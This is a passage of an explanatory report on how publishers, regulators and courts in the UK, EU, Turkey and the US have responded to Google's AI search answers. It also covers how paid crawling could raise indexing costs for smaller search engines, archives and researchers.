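Publishers' predictions from June 2026 suggest that few sites would use the switch. Paul Bannister of Raptive told Digiday he doubted that anyone would. Subscription publications seemed more likely to experiment than sites that depend on advertising. Phil Andraos of Reuters Digital said there was "not enough data" to decide quickly, because Google showed publishers how often they appeared in AI answers but not how often people clicked.

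Stuart Forrest, formerly of the magazine publisher Bauer Media, feared that Google would treat low use as proof that publishers were content. Low use would be weak evidence of that, because both newspapers in the two-newspaper example admit Google for free although they would prefer to be paid.

The missing click data should now begin to arrive. Dobler (2026) explains in *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen* that Google had to start reporting these clicks for UK users on 3 December. The CMA does not require separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google must also label visits from its AI features, so that publishers can check for themselves whether those visitors stay, subscribe or leave at once.

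### Investigations in Europe and an order in Turkey

In December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google abused its dominance by using publishers' content for AI answers without paying them appropriately or letting them refuse this use and still appear in search results. The investigation also covers the use of YouTube videos to train AI.

In August 2026 the Commission asked publishers about Google's new opt-out, including whether they planned to use it and which commercial factors affected their decision, according to The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). Stanciuc's *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (2026) says the answers, due on 28 August, may decide whether the Commission considers the opt-out sufficient. If few publishers plan to use it because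 they fear losing traffic, Google will find it harder to argue that the opt-out solves the problem.

AI Overviews reached France only on 22 July 2026. Within weeks, a French press association asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for them (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). Five publishers' groups then took evidence from the French launch to the European Commission (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The Commission was still investigating at the end of October. It can fine Google up to 10% of the company's worldwide annual revenue.

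Turkey has acted faster. In an interim order of 8 October 2026, its competition authority told Google to let news sites leave AI Overviews and AI Mode without losing their place in search. *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the order also bans discrimination and requires "value-based terms" for news publishers. The order comes closer to requiring payment than the CMA did, but it applies only while the authority completes its case.

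### Why US antitrust law has not helped publishers

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal court in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally kept its monopoly in search. Publishers hoped his remedies would include a right to refuse AI uses of their content. The News/Media Alliance (2025), a US trade body, asked him to ensure that publishers could opt out selectively.

Mehta refused in September 2025, writing in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that giving publishers more choice "bears no relationship to Google's unlawful acts". Google had broken the law by paying phone makers and browser companies to make it their default search engine. A remedy has to address the violation, and those payments were not how Google got publishers' articles. But Mehta acknowledged that publishers were "caught between a rock and a hard place", according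 to PPC Land.

Google appealed that ruling in January 2026, and the US Justice Department and a group of states followed in February, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). The Justice Department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on 21 October, shows that the appeals court had not set a date for argument.

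Publishers have also sued Google themselves. In March 2026 Mehta, of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, dismissed the claims of the Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich too. A company that sues under antitrust law has to show the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent, in the market where competition has suffered. The two publishers described themselves as suppliers of content to Google's search engine and, alternatively, as buyers of its traffic. Mehta found that neither description gave them the right to sue over the search market.

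Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, tried a different theory, coercive reciprocal dealing. It argued that Google used its monopoly to force a trade, giving publishers search traffic only if they also supplied articles for AI answers. *Google Moves To Toss Penske Media's AI Overview Suit* (Varona, 2026) reports that Google said it was lawfully refusing to deal on Penske's preferred terms. Google denied in a later filing that any "unspoken, unwritten 'bargain'" existed, according to MLex's *Google files reply supporting dismissal of Penske Media's US antitrust claims* (2026).

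On 30 September 2026 Mehta dismissed Penske's lawsuit and a similar one from Chegg, an education company. *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* (Bryant, 2026) quotes his central point that publishers expect traffic from Google but "an expectation is not an agreement". For the purposes of this claim, therefore, the exchange of pages for visits that supported the open web for decades was never an agreement that Google could force on publishers.

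Mehta said he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers, but thought antitrust law could not substitute for legislation. The ruling does not decide whether Google infringed copyright, and the companies can appeal (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). For now, no court order gives US publishers what UK law has given sites since 3 December, so they must rely on whatever controls Google chooses to offer.

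### Google's case for not paying

Google's best argument is that a search listing is worth a great deal to the site listed. Publishers have fought for decades to stay in the index, which supports this. Walker's 45% figure suggests that even the extracts German publishers wanted Google to pay for were bringing them readers. A newspaper that is better off being listed by Google has a weak claim to be paid for ordinary indexing.

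The argument is less convincing for AI answers, because the value comes mainly from the search listing, and Google supplies both the listing and the answers. Google replies that sites can now refuse the AI answers separately. Before June 2026 they hardly could, because a site that refused also had to give up its extracts in search results. Sites can now do so in principle, but a site that refuses alone gains little.

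Google also told the CMA that publishers would free-ride if they could opt out of training but still appear in AI answers outside search, because those answers depend on trained models. The complaint has some merit, but publishers could also accuse Google of free-riding if it trains on their articles without paying and then competes with them for readers.

Google says it will pay for some access but not for training on open web pages. According to Digiday, Google regards an AI answer with no brand, link or attribution as "non-expressive" and outside copyright, while an answer that credits a publisher may call for payment. This distinction would give Google a reason not to credit publishers. It also fits poorly with copyright law, because an answer can copy a reporter's sentences whether or not it names the newspaper.

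### Bargaining as a group

If refusing alone is futile, publishers might agree to refuse together. In the example of the two newspapers, a binding agreement would get each newspaper the extra $5,000 a month. But competition law generally treats such an agreement as a cartel, because the members are competitors fixing a price.

US antitrust law is especially strict. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal price-fixing, even though the lawyers were badly paid and the city was the only buyer of this work. A bill to let American news publishers bargain jointly with platforms passed a Senate committee in 2022 but never became law.

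Competitors can sometimes legally sell a joint licence. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court refused to treat a single licence covering thousands of composers' songs as automatically illegal. The licence saved buyers from negotiating with each composer, and the composers could still license their songs separately. Publishers could copy this arrangement. Their freedom to license separately would help make it lawful, but it would also let Google sign them up one at a time.

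UK and EU law also prohibit competitors from fixing prices, but exempt agreements whose benefits reach consumers and outweigh the harm to competition. British newspapers already license press clippings through a joint company, NLA Media Access, and a tribunal can review its terms if buyers object. Most Danish publishers negotiate with technology companies through one organisation, which has reached agreements with Google and Microsoft over search. The Danish organisation can license the right over extracts that EU law gives press publishers but UK law does not.

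SPUR, the UK publishers' coalition, works on common standards for how AI companies use and license content. Its members can generally agree on technical formats and reporting rules as long as each sets its own prices. Shared standards would make deals cheaper to negotiate, and could help against an AI company whose crawler publishers can block without losing much. But they don't stop a member from letting Google crawl its site for free while the others hold out for payment. Even if SPUR's members firmly agreed to hold out, Google could still use the outlets that hadn't joined, which would usually carry the same facts.

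Cloudflare planned to block Googlebot on every site that refused AI training, but abandoned the plan. The block would have been something like a joint refusal by publishers, without any agreement between them.

A regulator can also remove the need for publishers to act together. In 2020, France's regulator barred Google from changing a publisher's listings during talks, so a French newspaper could ask Google for money without first losing readers to a rival.

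## Would paid access leave fewer companies able to index the web?

If publishers charge for crawling but can't make Google pay, the cost falls on others who want to copy the web, such as rival search engines, AI start-ups, archives and researchers. Few companies maintain a large index even now. In 2020 the CMA found that only Google and Microsoft did so at scale for English-language pages, at a time when hardly any site charged crawlers. Fees therefore didn't cause this concentration, but they could make it harder to reverse. Reddit is the best example so far. It sold access to Google and then shut out most of Google's competitors.

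### Reddit's licence and the search engines it blocked

In February 2024, on the day it filed to go public, Reddit announced a deal to license its content to Google. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Google pays $60 million a year and gets new posts in real time. The $60 million figure originally came from unnamed sources. Reddit's prospectus disclosed only that its data licences were worth $203 million in total, over two to three years. A few months later, Reddit made a similar deal with OpenAI for an estimated $70 million a year.

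Around 25 June 2024, Reddit changed its robots.txt to disallow every path for every crawler. Willison (2024) noticed that a request sent through one of Google's testing tools seemed to get a different file. In late July, 404 Media's *Google Is the Only Search Engine That Works on Reddit Now* reported that Bing, Mojeek and Qwant found no Reddit posts from the previous week, although older ones still appeared. DuckDuckGo showed seven links without descriptions, but those links were gone when Engadget repeated the test for *AI search engines that don’t pay up can’t index Reddit content*.

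Reddit denied that the block was related to Google's payments. It told Engadget that it blocks any crawler whose operator won't promise not to train AI on what it collects. Heise's *Reddit locks out search engines and AI bots* quotes a spokesperson who said some search engines were "unable or unwilling to make enforceable commitments". This is plausible in Microsoft's case, since Engadget's unnamed source said Microsoft had refused Reddit's terms because it thought its standard web controls were enough. But Reddit didn't object to all AI training, since it had sold Google the right to do it. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, soon made clear that he wanted Microsoft and AI search engines to pay, according to Search Engine Land's *Reddit CEO to Microsoft and AI search engines*.

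Reddit's explanation fits less well for Mojeek, a small British search engine with its own index. Mojeek's chief executive, Colin Hayhurst, said he had contacted Reddit about the block and heard nothing, which had never happened to him with any other site. By his account, then, Reddit had not offered Mojeek any terms to refuse. A thread on Mojeek's forum quotes him as saying that losing Reddit alone "is not a huge deal" but that he worried about the precedent.

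Kagi, a subscription-based search engine, was one of two small search engines that kept fresh Reddit results. According to 404 Media, it bought part of its index from Google. Kagi has since explained that it gets Google's results through outside companies that collect them, because Google won't license them on terms Kagi can accept. Kagi therefore depends on the kind of scraping that Google is suing SerpApi over.

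The other was Brave, whose crawler doesn't send a distinctive name. Brave says this stops sites from discriminating against it, and that it skips any page Googlebot isn't allowed to fetch. This policy lets a small search engine crawl any page open to Google, but it would fail on a site that required a signature from every crawler.

### Reddit in late 2026

Google's licence with Reddit is close to expiring. In July, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two companies were discussing a renewal, and that Reddit had also considered ending Google's use of its posts for AI training (Quartz, 2026). Reddit's leaders doubted that the deal still served the company, because Google's AI answers were reducing visits to other sites.

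The licences bring in a useful but small part of Reddit's income. In the third quarter of 2026, $48 million of its $895 million revenue came from sources other than advertising, including data licences (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). If Google and OpenAI still pay the reported prices, they account for about two-thirds of that $48 million.

On 29 October, Huffman announced that Reddit would become mainly a site for people who log in. *Reddit plans to make logins the norm after 20 years* (Rijo, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the vast majority of unauthorized access" happens through pages that logged-out visitors can read. Reddit will test the change outside the United States before extending it. *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026) reports that visitors from a search engine or a shared link will still see the linked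 post, and that Reddit will go on selling licences. The exception for search visitors will mostly help engines that Reddit lets index new posts, because an engine without a licence has no new posts to link to. Requiring a login would also make new posts harder to collect without permission.

### The bill for ten billion pages

Reddit negotiated a fixed sum with each buyer. If thousands of sites instead posted a price per page, a new search engine's costs would depend on how many pages it fetched and how often. Suppose it wants an index of ten billion pages and every site charges a tenth of a cent per fetch, the price Exa charges developers for a page's text. Fetching every page once would cost $10 million, and refreshing the index every month would cost $120 million a year.

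The total depends heavily on how many sites charge and how much:

| Price per fetch | A tenth of pages charge | Every page charges |
|---|---|---|
| $0.001 | $12 million a year | $120 million a year |
| $0.01 | $120 million a year | $1.2 billion a year |

The engine could save a lot if a reliable signal let it skip pages that haven't changed. Cloudflare estimates that such pages take up more than half of well-behaved crawling. At that rate, each refresh would cost less than $5 million. The first year, with one full pass and eleven partial ones, would cost under $65 million, and later years under $60 million. The actual saving could be quite different, because Cloudflare's figure covers bots that return on many different schedules. Conroy announced in July that Cloudflare planned to make such a signal widely available to search crawlers by the end of the year.

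Even the reduced bill is far more than the smallest independent search engines could afford. Kagi passed 50,000 subscribers in 2025. If each paid $10 a month, Kagi would take in $6 million a year, which wouldn't cover a single pass. Mojeek says its index contains more than eight billion pages, so refreshing it once would cost about $8 million.

Brave is bigger, and says its index covers more than 30 billion pages and that it updates over 100 million of them a day. At a tenth of a cent each, those updates would cost at least $36.5 million a year. Brave doesn't publish its revenue, but it earns money from advertising and from selling search results to AI developers, so it might be able to pay if only some sites charged.

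The burden looks most unequal when measured per search. Brave has reported about 20 billion searches a year and Google about 5 trillion, so a bill of $120 million would come to 0.6 cents per search for Brave and 0.0024 cents for Google. Google's index is much larger, but even if it paid for 400 billion pages every month, the cost would be about a tenth of a cent per search, compared with the roughly four cents per search it earns from search advertising.

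### Exclusive deals and free access for Google

A dominant search engine can also gain by paying a site to exclude rival search engines. Suppose Google earns $100 million a year from searches for product advice while only it can show a particular forum's posts. If a rival could show them too, Google would earn $70 million and the rival $20 million. Google would then pay up to $30 million to keep the posts to itself, while the rival would pay at most $20 million to get them. A monopolist can outbid a newcomer whenever competition would reduce their combined profit, here from $100 million to $90 million. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument about patents in 1982.

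Nothing public shows that Google paid Reddit for exclusivity, and Reddit's deal with OpenAI suggests otherwise. But a website can shut out Google's competitors without an exclusive contract. A local newspaper that charges every crawler except Googlebot raises costs for every search engine except Google, which it relies on for readers, even if it doesn't intend to. The newspaper would lose almost no readers by shutting out Mojeek, so it has little reason to spend time exempting Mojeek or adding it to a list of crawlers that its robots.txt admits.

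### Reasons to expect less harm

Few companies built large indexes even when crawling was free. A search engine also needs a lot of computing power, and data on what people click helps it rank results well. In August 2025 Microsoft closed the service that let small companies build on Bing's results, which made it more important for them to have their own index. Crawling fees would add to these barriers, most of which would remain even if crawling were free.

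Much of the web is already closed to Google's AI rivals. Weiss and colleagues estimate that Google has access to about twice as much information as the leading AI companies, because sites that refuse AI crawlers still admit Googlebot. They don't explain how they measured this, and Cloudflare benefits when publishers worry about Google. If the estimate is roughly right, prices could help the companies that are now shut out, since a start-up could buy the budget story for a tenth of a cent instead of being refused it.

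The start-up is worse off on pages it could previously fetch for free, so the effect on competition depends on which sites begin to charge. More companies will be able to use these sites' pages if most of the sites now block AI crawlers, and fewer will if most now admit everyone.

Charging per use removes most of the fixed cost, because an engine with few customers owes little. At a fifth of a cent per query, a start-up with ten million queries a month would pay $20,000 a month, while Google would pay more than $800 million. The start-up could build its index first and pay as customers arrived. But a publisher that didn't trust an unknown company's query count might ask for a minimum fee, which would bring back part of the fixed cost. Google also sets the rates in its own pilot, so a start-up paying a fifth of a cent could still pay more per answer than Google does.

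Posted prices also help small buyers, because they avoid negotiation. OpenAI can afford months of talks with News Corp, but a start-up's purchase of 300 articles is too small to justify the cost of negotiating. If Reddit had posted a price, even a high one, Mojeek could at least have decided whether to pay it.

### Common Crawl, archives and researchers

Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has published free copies of web pages since 2008, has no customers to pass a fee on to. AI developers, search start-ups and academics use its copies. A typical crawl now covers two to three billion pages, so a fee of a tenth of a cent per page would cost it $2 million to $3 million per crawl. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023.

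Publishers have a sensible reason to refuse Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, because any page it copies becomes available to every AI developer, including those the publisher has blocked by name.

*Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, examined the robots.txt files and terms of use of about 14,000 web domains that supply three large training datasets, all drawn mainly from Common Crawl. Within a year, new robots.txt rules had fully restricted about 5% of the text in one dataset, C4, and more than 28% of the text from its most actively maintained and important sources. Terms of use restricted crawling for 45% of C4's text.

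More recent studies find that blocking varies greatly by the kind of site. In October 2026, about 15% of SEOmator's leading domains disallowed OpenAI's GPTBot, but Mehri and colleagues found that only 18 of their 569 start-ups, or 3.2%, blocked any training crawler. Only three blocked an AI search crawler. Thirteen blocked CCBot, which the nonprofit Common Crawl runs, and 11 blocked GPTBot. These numbers are too small to show a real difference between the two, but Common Crawl's nonprofit status didn't exempt it from being blocked.

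Mehri and colleagues also cite research in which reputable news sites restricted AI crawlers far more often than sites that spread misinformation did. If that pattern holds, a free archive that respects these restrictions will lose reputable news faster than misinformation.

The Internet Archive, whose Wayback Machine preserves old versions of web pages, has lost access for similar reasons. In July 2024 Reddit told 9to5Google that the Archive's crawler and one for academic research could still access its site. In August 2025 it restricted the Wayback Machine to Reddit's home page, saying that AI companies had been taking posts from the archived copies. Nieman Lab reported in January 2026 that *The Guardian* and *The New York Times* had also limited the Archive's access. A newspaper that blocks the Archive to keep out AI companies also stops outsiders from preserving the original versions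 of articles it later changes.

A charge per fetch would be especially expensive for researchers who share datasets as lists of links. CommonPool, the image dataset that Lee and colleagues studied, contains 12.8 billion web addresses with captions but no pictures, so each team has to download the images again. At a tenth of a cent an image, each team would pay $12.8 million for the full dataset, or $12,800 for the smallest version, which has 12.8 million images. Lee and colleagues could download only about three-quarters of the images in that version even without a charge.

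Sites could exempt non-commercial crawlers, and signatures would help them confirm that a request came from a university. But the data those crawlers collect could still be used commercially later. LAION compiled its dataset for research, and Stability AI used it to train a commercial image generator.

### What Google has to share

Courts and regulators have tried to help Google's rivals by making Google share some of its data. In the US search case, Judge Mehta ordered Google to give "qualified competitors" data from its web index and data on what its users do, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six-year search remedies*. Google must also supply some ready-made search results, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Judge Keeps Heat on Google Over Search Data Sharing* (2026).

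The index data doesn't include the pages themselves. Particle.news' *Google Seeks Stay of Court-Ordered Search Data Sharing* lists what it does include, such as each page's address, when Google first and last crawled it, and a score for how likely it is to be spam. A rival could learn that the budget story exists and where to find it, but would still have to send its own crawler to the newspaper, which could refuse it or charge. The data would mainly save the rival from paying for spam and duplicates.

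Google says in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that these duties would threaten people's privacy and discourage competitors from building their own products. The second objection is stronger against sharing ready-made results than against sharing index data. A company that can show Google's results has less reason to crawl the web, but a list of addresses is useful only to a company that crawls.

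In May 2026, Mehta refused to pause the data sharing during Google's appeal, partly because he expected the sharing to take time to begin anyway. Perlman (2026), in *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties*, reports that Google can ask again once a competitor is due to receive the data. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the entire judgment, so a rival that relied on the data could later lose access to it.

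The EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest online platforms, covers different information. Google must share anonymised data on what people search for, which results they see and which they click. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission adopted detailed instructions for this, which also benefit AI chatbots with search functions, according to its page *Alphabet specification proceedings*. According to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, Google's privacy method had removed almost every rare search, which made the data nearly useless. The instructions require Google to provide much more detail, at a price based on its costs of sharing the data. The marketing company Dataiads gives January 2027 as the starting date.

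For a search engine with a limited crawling budget, data on which pages people click could be more useful than a list of addresses. The engine could pay for those pages first and leave the rest of its ten billion until it had more money.

### Sharing an index, or offering equal terms

Search engines could also share the cost of crawling. A group of European universities and computing centres has been building the Open Web Index since 2022. It collects pages once and lets others build search services on them, and it opened to outside researchers and companies in June 2025. The EU's €8.5 million grant would cover roughly one pass in the ten-billion-page example, so the project could not afford to pay sites at that rate. Ecosia and Qwant, two European search engines, are building a commercial index together.

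If ten search engines shared one index and split the $120 million bill, each would pay $12 million. But publishers would see that one fetch served ten companies, and could raise the price or forbid sharing. A shared index would work better with payment per use, since each engine would then pay for its own searches.

A different remedy would have sites offer every search engine the same terms for the same use. EU law already applies this principle to Google, which must share its search data on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms". For ordinary indexing, equal terms would nearly always mean free access, because sites don't charge Google. A newspaper would lose little by agreeing, apart from the cost of serving more crawlers.

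Charging every company the same price for AI uses would put small companies at a disadvantage. If Brave and Google bought the same pages at the same price per fetch, Brave would pay 250 times as much per search. Charging a percentage of revenue would be fairer to small companies, though harder to check. Equal terms also help only if sites offer them. Reddit said it would consider working with other search engines, but it didn't answer Mojeek.

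### Cloudflare between the crawler and the site

Cloudflare could make it much easier for small companies to buy access. More than 20% of the web is behind its network, and a start-up could, in principle, use one account to pay any participating site there. Cloudflare would also have a reason to admit newcomers, because it would earn more from a market with many buyers than from one with three.

The same arrangement gives Cloudflare great influence over who can crawl. It decides which bots count as verified, whether a crawler is for search or training, and what new sites allow by default. Its customers include nearly 80% of leading AI companies, according to Weiss and colleagues, as well as the sites those companies want to crawl. When Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots, Perplexity could respond publicly, and newspapers reported the dispute. If Cloudflare wrongly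 classed a three-person search start-up's bot as a training crawler, the start-up would find it much harder to get attention.

Conroy describes Cloudflare's programme for signalling which pages have changed as neutral and open to every answer engine "willing to play fair", but Cloudflare decides what counts as playing fair.

Competition protects websites from Cloudflare better than it protects crawlers. A newspaper that dislikes Cloudflare's terms can move to Akamai, Fastly or AWS, but a search engine that wants to index the newspaper's articles has to deal with whichever company the newspaper chose. Telephone companies have similar power over one another, because only the network a person subscribes to can connect a call to that person. European regulators responded by capping what networks charge each other for those calls.

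Tools such as Chowdhury's terms.txt could reduce the dependence without a price cap, because a newspaper that charged crawlers from its own server could admit Mojeek and bill it without Cloudflare's approval.
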